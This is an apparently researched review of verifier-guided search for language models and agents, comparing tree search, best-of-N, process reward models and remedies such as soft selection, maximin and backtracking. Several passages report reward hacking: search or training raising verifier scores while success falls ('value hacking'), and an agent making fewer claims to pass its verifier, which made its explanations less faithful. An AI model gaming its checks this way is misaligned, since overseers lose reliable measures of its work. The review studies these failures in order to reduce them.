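In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Chen, White and colleagues tested tree search with a verifier whose accuracy they could set. The language model CodeLlama-13B turned plain-English questions into database queries and wrote short Python programs for GSM8K problems. The simulated verifier gave each program its true score with a set probability and otherwise reversed it, so that a 0 became a 1.

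Chen, White and colleagues found that tree search did worse than best-of-N, which they call re-ranking, when the verifier's accuracy was 80% or less. At 90% accuracy, tree search improved sharply and outperformed best-of-N. They conclude that tree search needs a verifier with at least 90% accuracy to be worthwhile.

That threshold depends on how the paper's search works. The search simulates completions of each candidate step and gives the step the highest score that any completion receives. If there are five completions and all are wrong, a verifier with 90% accuracy gives at least one of them a reversed score 41% of the time, and a verifier with 80% accuracy does so 67% of the time. Averaging the scores would have made the search less sensitive to these errors. In the paper's significance tests, tree search beat best-of-N only with a perfect verifier, and only on one of the three sets of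 problems.

Real verifiers were much more accurate when they were given the results of running a program. On Spider, one of the two sets of database questions, GPT-3.5 ranked a correct query above a wrong one 67% of the time from the text alone, and 90% of the time when it also had the results. Even so, with the best verifier on Spider, tree search answered 67.5% correctly and best-of-N 70.3%. In 28 cases only best-of-N was right, and in 17 of these the verifier had scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, tree search rarely explored anything else.

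These experiments show that running a program can make a verifier much better. They don't establish a 90% threshold for web or software agents, because the search could rerun any program without restoring anything.

### Results on websites

With GPT-4o as the base model, Koh and colleagues' search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. On the 200-task subset, success was 32.0% when the agent explored up to 5 pages before each decision and 37.0% when it explored up to 20. Considering more candidate actions and searching deeper both raised success. At a depth of one action, success was 26.0% with three candidates and 32.0% with five. With five candidates, it rose to 35.0% at a depth of two and 37.0% at a depth of five.

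Using the same verifier to choose among complete runs gave a success rate of about 30%, and using more than seven runs hardly helped. The fairest comparison is between a 5-page search and five complete runs, which take about the same compute. The search was ahead by at least two points, or about four tasks out of 200, which is only weak evidence that step-by-step search is better. Success never fell as the search grew, but the searches were small, and the comparison includes only success rates, not the verifier's scores.

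Dihan and colleagues report a steeper rise on WebArena, from 24.4% with a budget of 5 steps to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. But this budget covers the whole task, so a small one also stops the agent before it can finish a long task. The rise is therefore weak evidence about the effect of search itself.

Their tests of the separate parts, on 155 tasks, are more informative. An agent that checked its actions for errors but proposed only one at a time solved 83 tasks. Letting it choose among several varied candidates raised this to 85. Adding a plain tree search lowered it to 80, and handling irreversible actions did not change that. Better rules for which action to explore next then raised it to 91, and the checked replay in a second tab raised it to 93. Differences of a few tasks could be chance, but nothing here suggests that being able to go back helps by itself.

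### Choosing actions before taking them

An agent that can't return to an earlier state can still use step-level best-of-n if the verifier scores proposed actions instead of their results. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) lists several recent web agents that choose actions this way, using a PRM or another ranker. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) measures how often such PRMs rank the preferred action first among five, and how often they do so at every step of a task. Ranking it first at every step is much harder because errors compound.

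Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, tested step-level best-of-16 in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. He trained a 3-billion-parameter agent in rounds and trained a new process reward model (PRM) on each round's results. The PRM estimates an action's value from the outcomes of runs that included it.

| Agent | One action per step | Best of 16 actions per step |
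|---|---|---|
| Before training with a PRM | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Search added 14 wins in the 134 test games after round 1, but only four after each of the other rounds. Choudhury also tried 1 to 32 candidates and found that later agents gained less from having more of them. He attributes this partly to over-optimization and partly to a lack of room for improvement, though the success rates alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

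Zainullina and colleagues combined step-level selection with best-of-N on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues from GitHub. Their verifier estimates the value of each proposed action. They call the step-level method "1-step lookahead", but it doesn't carry out any action before choosing. The next table gives success on 50 of the problems with two base models. The Qwen model has 72 billion parameters, and they trained it further on successful runs.

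| Method | Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One run, best of 4 actions per step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Best of 5 runs, best of 4 actions per step | 40.0% | 40.0% |

For Qwen, choosing among candidate actions at each step of one run did as well as choosing among five runs. It also took much less computation, because most of the computation in a long task goes into reading the history, which the candidates share. Choosing among five runs worked better for GPT-4o, whose runs hadn't been in the verifier's training data. Combining the two methods worked best for both models. These comparisons used 50 problems, so a difference of a few points might not hold on another sample. On the full set of problems, Qwen reached 40.8% with 8 candidates per step and 15 runs.

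Recent agents start from much higher success rates. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a verifier with 4 billion parameters to choose among complete runs. Success reached 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. A single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% and 81.8%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, chose from the same runs, success was 75.8% and 84.3%. The small verifier chose only once, among complete runs, so these results don't show how well it would choose at every step.

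### Rising scores and falling success

To detect over-optimization, researchers have to measure both the verifier's score and true success as the search grows. Few studies of agents have done this. Xi and colleagues found the clearest drop in success when they ran beam searches on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They kept 2, 4 or 8 prefixes and tried the same number of actions from each, so the verifier compared 4, 16 or 64 candidates per round.

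| Base model | Verifier | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Outcome verifier | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | PRM trained on value only | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | AgentPRM | 30.5% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | Outcome verifier | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | PRM trained on value only | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
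| 3 billion parameters | AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

AgentPRM (not Choudhury's system of the same name) learns each action's value and how much that value changes from one action to the next. Its results improved throughout. With the smaller base model, the outcome verifier's success rate fell by more than half. That verifier was trained on complete runs but used to score partial ones, so its highest scores may have gone to runs that only looked finished. In BabyAI, a simple grid game, the success rate with the same kind of verifier rose from 73.8% to 78.8%. These results include success rates but not the verifier's scores, so they are consistent with over-optimization but don't demonstrate it.

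Choudhury plotted both success and the PRM's score, but during training rather than search. After 400 training steps with a PRM built from 10,000 runs, success fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's score kept rising. This shows that an agent can exploit errors in this PRM. It doesn't show that the same errors would affect best-of-16, because training is a harder test for a PRM than search is.

Zainullina and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect in a search. When their verifier chose the actions, its average score for failed runs went up, which they call "value hacking". Overall success also rose, so the search was still worthwhile. The runs that still failed may have come closer to succeeding than failed runs without search, in which case part of the increase in score was justified. Success stopped improving at 8 candidates per step, and they think a better verifier could make use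 of more. But they compared the verifier's scores only with and without search, not for each number of candidates.

An agent can also raise its score by consulting its verifier before it commits. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studied an agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. When the agent claims that a feature of the data matters, the verifier removes the feature, retrains the system and checks whether accuracy drops. In some runs, the agent could try up to four such removals before submitting each design. On four of the six datasets, it made fewer claims in these runs, and a larger share of them passed. Its explanations also became less faithful on held-out data, although the scoring method may explain part of the decline. The experiment used one model and three runs per condition, and the agent searched over designs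 instead of actions.

Lee and colleagues also propose checking whether a verifier influences the search before calling it robust. They divide its average contribution to the search's objective by the standard deviation of accuracy across the designs. In their original setup this ratio was below 0.09, so the verifier could hardly have misled the search. They then raised the ratio above 40 on some datasets and looked for the easiest trick, which is to make fewer claims so that the safe ones dominate the average. The agent could do this when told to, but it didn't discover it during the search. It had little chance to, because each run had only 16 to 19 rounds and the agent got no feedback on how many claims it had made.

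## Ways to make the search exploit the verifier less

The simplest remedy is to search less. A developer can stop widening the search at an estimated limit, such as Dalal and colleagues' largest useful pool, or call the verifier less often, as VG-Search does. Either way, the verifier also catches fewer ordinary mistakes. Other remedies keep the search at full size but change how it chooses, which prefixes it keeps, or whether it can go back, or they improve the verifier.

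### Choosing in proportion to the score

When a search always takes the highest score, a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Soft best-of-n makes the choice partly random. It draws n candidates with scores s₁ to sₙ and picks candidate i with probability

e^(sᵢ/λ) / (e^(s₁/λ) + … + e^(sₙ/λ)).

The temperature λ sets how much the scores matter. Near zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, and at very high values it picks at random, which leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. At the second step of the ticket problem, with λ = 0.1, the search would choose the £28 misreading (score 0.88) 60% of the time and the correct £52 (0.84) 40% of the time. It would almost never choose £54 (0.10).

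The rule limits the effect of a flaw in the verifier. If scores lie between 0 and 1, selection can't multiply a candidate's probability by more than e^(1/λ), however many candidates it compares. For example, suppose a solution has 20 steps, and that 90% of the base model's steps are right and score 0.8, 9% are ordinary mistakes and score 0.4, and 1% are wrong but score 1.0. The table gives the chance that all 20 steps are right.

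| Candidates per step | Best-of-n | Soft, λ = 0.1 | Soft, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 45% | 53% | 47% |
| 16 | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 42% |

With soft selection, adding candidates still makes the result worse here, but the decline levels off. However, the search sometimes picks a step the verifier has correctly scored low. The best temperature depends on how common the flawed steps are, which a developer usually doesn't know.

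*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that as the number of candidates n grows, the output distribution approaches a target in which each output's probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(score/λ). For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the output distribution from this target is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 16 candidates, the bound is 0.09 nats at λ = 0.5 but 344 nats at λ = 0.1, so it is too loose to be useful when selection is strong.

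The paper also uses the additive model described earlier to compare applying the rule at every step with applying it once to complete outputs. Its formula for complete outputs is wrong, because it implies that longer outputs need fewer samples under mild selection. A corrected calculation still supports the paper's conclusion that selecting at every step needs far fewer samples. Suppose each step scores 0 or 1 with equal probability and λ is 1 for each step. For 20-step outputs, about 450 complete outputs or 43 candidates per step are enough to get within 0.1 nats of the target. For 80-step outputs, the numbers are about 50 million complete outputs or 171 candidates per step. The paper has no experiments with language models.

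Particle methods apply the same idea to several prefixes at once. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025), the base model extends each of n prefixes, called particles, by one step, and the verifier scores them. The search then draws n new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probabilities that rise with the score, so it may copy a high-scoring prefix several times and drop a low-scoring one. If two of four particles contain the £28 step and two the £52 step, resampling with λ = 0.1 eliminates the £52 step only 13% of the time.

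Puri and colleagues report a scaling rate 4 to 16 times better than that of deterministic searches on mathematics problems. But repeated drawing loses good prefixes by chance. If all the scores are equal, the particles eventually all descend from a single original, which is equally likely to be any of them. So if only one of four particles is viable and the verifier can't tell them apart, a long enough search loses it three times in four. Rohatgi and colleagues note that particle methods typically can't go back to a discarded prefix and have no guarantees for a fixed amount of compute.

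### Relying less on the verifier

Yu and colleagues tested random selection on the same beam searches whose failures they had studied. Each selection kept eight of 64 candidates, and the verifier was an outcome value model. Among selections where the pool contained at least one viable prefix, they measured how often at least one survived. They counted a prefix as viable if the base model, completing it 4 or 16 times, reached the right answer at least once.

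One change was to keep eight prefixes drawn by the softmax rule above instead of the top eight. Another, tested separately, was a rollout, in which the base model completes each candidate once and the same verifier scores the complete output. The table gives the change in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B. For the last two columns, the training data contained no problems of the difficulty level tested.

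| Change to the selection | GSM8K | MATH | MATH level 4, untrained | MATH level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Rollout score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| Half rollout score, half original score | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

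At a temperature of 10, a candidate that scores 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0, so the eight prefixes were drawn almost at random. They were still more likely to include a viable prefix than the verifier's top eight were, which is strong evidence that the top eight often shared a mistake.

This result doesn't show that a search should choose at random. The measure counts a selection as successful if at least one viable prefix survives, which random draws often achieve. If a quarter of the 64 candidates are viable, eight random draws include at least one viable prefix 91% of the time, but on average six of the eight are not viable. A search that selected this way throughout would hardly use the verifier. Yu and colleagues measured the gains at single selections and didn't report the accuracy of complete searches that used either method.

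The rollout helped most when the search ignored the original score, which suggests that this verifier scores complete outputs more accurately than partial ones. It also takes a lot of compute. In a ten-step solution with 64 candidates per round, the search generates 640 steps and the rollouts add 2,880. Because the same verifier scores the rollouts, any errors in how it scores complete outputs remain.

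### Keeping prefixes that differ

The maximin search of Joo and Klabjan is deterministic in its aim but judges the kept prefixes as a set. From the pool, it looks for the m prefixes that maximise

(sum of their scores) − B · √(sum of Kᵢⱼ over all i and j in the set).

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of prefixes i and j, from 0 for unrelated prefixes to 1 for identical ones. The search calculates it from the angle between the PRM's internal representations of the two prefixes. The sum includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1. B sets the strength of the penalty, and B = 0 gives ordinary beam search.

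Suppose a beam of width 2 has to keep two of three steps: two wordings of the £28 misreading, with scores of 0.88 and 0.86, and the correct £52, with a score of 0.84. The two wordings have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the correct step. With B = 0.1, the pair of wordings has a value of 1.74 − 0.1 · √3.8, or 1.545. The first wording and the correct step have a value of 1.72 − 0.1 · √2.4, or 1.565, so the search keeps the correct step. If B were below 0.05, it would keep both wordings of the mistake.

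The penalty also protects against errors that similar prefixes share. Joo and Klabjan assume that the verifier's error varies smoothly, so that similar prefixes have similar errors, and that the error function's size is at most B. They prove that the penalty then equals the largest total error the kept set could have. Four identical prefixes could each be overrated by B, for a total of 4B. Four unrelated prefixes could be overrated by at most 2B in total, because an error function of that size can't overrate all four by B at once. The search therefore maximises the kept set's total true value in the worst case, which is where the name comes from.

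They also work out when the penalty lets a viable prefix into a beam of width w that is full of similar wrong prefixes. Let α be the lowest similarity between the beam's weakest member and the other members, and β the highest similarity between the viable prefix and those other members. Replacing the weakest member with the viable prefix improves the objective if the gap between their scores is less than B · (α − β) · (w − 1)/w. With w = 4, B = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the limit is about 0.05, so the replacement improves the objective even if the viable prefix scores 0.04 lower.

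If the search keeps only one prefix, the penalty is always B and changes nothing, so maximin can't help step-level best-of-n. Maximin also offers little protection against a PRM flaw that affects very different prefixes, such as a preference for confident wording. The PRM's scores also still determine the final answer.

Finding the best set exactly gets hard as the pool grows. Choosing 4 of 16 candidates allows only 1,820 possible sets, but choosing 16 of 64 allows about 490 trillion. The search therefore builds a good set one prefix at a time, with some randomness, then makes up to 30 swaps that improve it. With 16 candidates, this added 0.27% to the running time.

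Joo and Klabjan tested maximin with two small base models and a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the size that Tiwari and colleagues found easiest to fool. Each method had a budget of 16 or 64 outputs, and the beam searches generated four continuations of each prefix they kept.

| Base model and budget | MATH-500: best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin | AIME 2024: best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin |
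|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 16.7% | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 8.9% |

On GSM8K, maximin scored between 0.2 points below beam search and 1.8 points above it. Across all 16 combinations of base model, budget and problem set, including AIME 2025, maximin was the best method in ten and tied for best in four. The paper includes those ties when it reports that maximin outperformed the other methods in 14 combinations.

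The paper also claims an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over beam search, but its results table gives about 28%, 3%, 26% and 9% for the four rows above. The text also gives larger AIME gains than the table. Even the table's averages depend mostly on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. In the first row, the rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement, but it means solving 5 problems instead of 2.7 on average over three runs. The gains on MATH-500 are a better guide. They are all positive, at 0.6 to 4.4 points, but each figure has a standard error of about two points.

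Maximin also held up better than beam search in the earlier noise test on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 changed its accuracy by only 1.4% of its starting value. This is a little surprising, because the theory behind the penalty concerns shared errors. One likely reason is that maximin sets B based on how much a solution's step scores vary. Noise raises that variation, so the search relies more on similarity, which the noise doesn't affect.

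Accuracy varied with B. On the same 100 problems, fixed values of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave 71%, 78%, 77% and 74%, compared with 79% for the automatic setting and 76% for beam search. With so few problems, most of these differences could be chance.

### Letting the search go back

Best-first search and MCTS can return to an earlier prefix, but they still favour whatever the verifier overrates. VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, backtracks at random in a way that cancels the verifier's errors on unfinished prefixes. Its target for sampling outputs is again p(y) · g(y), the base model's probability times the goal's weight.

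VGB walks around the tree of prefixes, starting at the empty one. At each move it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it either deletes the latest step or adds a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- delete the latest step: V(prefix)
- add a given step: p(step | prefix) · V(prefix + step)

Here V is the verifier's value estimate. If V is too high for a prefix, the walk is more likely to enter that prefix, but also more likely to backtrack from it.

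To see why the errors cancel, we can multiply both weights at a prefix by the base model's probability of writing that prefix. The link between any prefix and its extension by one step then has weight p(extension) · V(extension) in both directions. In the long run, a walk with symmetric weights spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A complete output y has only one link, back to its last prefix, with weight p(y) · V(y). If an exact check supplies the value of complete outputs, this weight is p(y) · g(y), which is the target. The values of unfinished prefixes don't appear in the target, but they affect how long the walk takes to reach these proportions and how much of its time it spends at complete outputs.

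Backtracking adds many moves to the search. When the values are exact, the weights of all the possible next steps add up to V(prefix), which is also the weight of going back, so half of the moves away from an unfinished prefix delete a step. A walk that goes forwards and backwards equally often needs about T² moves to get T steps deep. The paper proves that if every value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, a walk of roughly T² · (1 + ε)⁴ moves is long enough. The walk then ends at a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T) and otherwise has to start again, so the total is about T³ moves. A known modification, which keeps the walk at complete outputs for longer, reduces this to about T².

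For a 20-step solution, that is 400 to 8,000 moves, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, compared with 20 for a search that never backtracks. If a step is a whole line of text, each move may also need several samples from the base model. Values that are wrong by a factor of two can multiply the computation by up to 16.

These assumptions are hard to meet. Mathematics problems with unknown answers have no exact check of complete outputs, and if a learned verifier is used instead, VGB reproduces its mistakes. The condition on the values also fails if a prefix that can succeed gets a score of zero, or if one that can't succeed gets a positive score. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second result that doesn't need an exact check. It only requires the ratio of estimated to true values and its inverse to both be close to 1 on average over prefixes from the target distribution.

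This second guarantee is much weaker. It requires a number of moves that grows as T⁵, and it only ensures that VGB doesn't make most of the target's outputs too rare. With 20 steps, values wrong by a factor of two, and 10% of the target's outputs left uncovered, even a covered output could be 38,400 times rarer than in the target. A PRM can also be accurate without meeting the condition. The paper shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful result if the errors are small only on average over the base model's outputs, or small only as differences instead of ratios. PRM training usually aims for errors that are small in one or both of these ways.

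The tests used small tasks whose answers could be checked exactly. In one, a language model trained on strings of brackets had to complete an unusual 16-bracket opening so that every bracket closed correctly. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and blockwise sampling, using up to 32 candidates per block so that the methods made roughly the same number of calls to the base model. No setting of either blockwise method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

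In another test, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than sampling without going back, with an error of 69.8 versus 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and the number of distinct cases. VGB also wrote more coherent sentences in a task that banned the letter "e", which required no trained verifier. The experiments stopped at the first complete output to save time, a shortcut the theory doesn't cover. They support VGB as a way to get a representative mixture of valid outputs, but they don't test whether it solves more mathematics problems than beam search.

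### Improving the verifier

A verifier that makes fewer mistakes helps every kind of search. One way to reduce mistakes is to use an ensemble, which scores each candidate with several verifiers and takes the average or lowest score. For example, if a flawed step gets 1.0 from two verifiers and 0.3 from two others, its average is 0.65, so it loses to a correct step that gets 0.8 from all four.

Averaging several verifiers' scores reduces only the errors they don't share. If half the variance of the error is common to all of them, averaging four verifiers reduces the error's standard deviation by 21%, and adding more can't reduce it by more than 29%. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that ensembles helped a lot when best-of-n chose among complete replies. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that some exploits survived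 because every member of the ensemble made similar errors.

Taking the lowest score from several verifiers protects better against a flaw in any one of them but rejects more good steps. If each of four verifiers independently underrates 5% of correct steps, about 19% of correct steps will be underrated by at least one verifier. In a beam search, such a mistake can remove the last viable prefix. Scoring with four verifiers also takes four times as much computation as scoring with one.

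Developers can also train the verifier on the prefixes that search selects, because these contain more of its mistakes than ordinary outputs do. If one candidate step in 1,000 fools the verifier into giving it the top score, 10,000 ordinary steps contain about ten examples, while 10,000 steps chosen by step-level best-of-16 contain about 159. A developer can run the search, label the selected prefixes by completing them several times or checking them by hand, retrain the verifier, and repeat. Repetition is necessary because the new verifier leads the search to different prefixes, which may contain different flaws.

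Joo and Klabjan describe several methods that update the verifier, the base model or both in this way. They object that these methods need extra training and sometimes known answers, and that retraining during use depends on the unfamiliar cases where quality is hardest to estimate. The last objection is weaker if the retraining happens beforehand, on problems with known answers. Labels from sampled completions would still reward right answers reached through faulty reasoning.

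A verifier can also reason before it gives a score. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained ThinkPRM to write out a check of the solution before judging its steps. Trained on 1% of the labels in PRM800K, it outperformed PRMs that score directly, in both best-of-N and guided search. Such a check can reveal that a fluent step rests on a misreading of the question, which a quick judgment of style would miss.

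Written checks take much more compute in step-level search than in best-of-N, because the search calls the verifier more often. If each check is as long as a ten-step solution, a beam search with 16 candidates per round writes 160 steps of solution and 1,600 steps of checking, whereas best-of-16 needs only 160 steps of checking. Reasoning before judging also doesn't guarantee the right balance of errors. GenPRM-7B, which also reasons first, wrongly rejected many correct steps.

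### Why a better verifier only moves the decline

The next table gives the success rate of step-level best-of-n if better training reduces the share of steps that fool the verifier. It uses the earlier 20-step problem, on which 90% of the base model's steps are right.

| Share of flawed steps | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 45% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
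| 0.1% | 79% | 92% | 73% | 28% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 81% | 99% | 97% | 88% | 60% |

Each improvement raises the best result and allows a wider search, but the results in every row eventually decline. Once n is large enough to avoid ordinary mistakes, the search succeeds only if none of the nT candidates is flawed. If a share f of steps is flawed, this happens with probability (1 − f)^(nT). If flaws are ten times rarer, the search can therefore compare about ten times as many candidates for the same loss, or run for ten times as many steps.

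The decline disappears only if the base model never writes a step that the verifier wrongly scores above the correct ones, or if the verifier's errors are harmless. For instance, when the errors followed the same normal distribution for good and bad candidates, widening the pool kept improving each selection. Ordinary accuracy tests can't easily show which case applies, because such rare flaws hardly appear in them.

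Running the search at several widths is more informative. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which presents a method for training PRMs, does this with beam searches that keep four prefixes and consider up to 48 candidates per round. In the example above, where the search keeps only one prefix, going from 16 to 48 candidates would lower the success rate from 73% to 38% if 0.1% of steps were flawed, and from 97% to 91% if 0.01% were. A beam of four would hide some of this difference, because a single flawed step can take only one of the four places.
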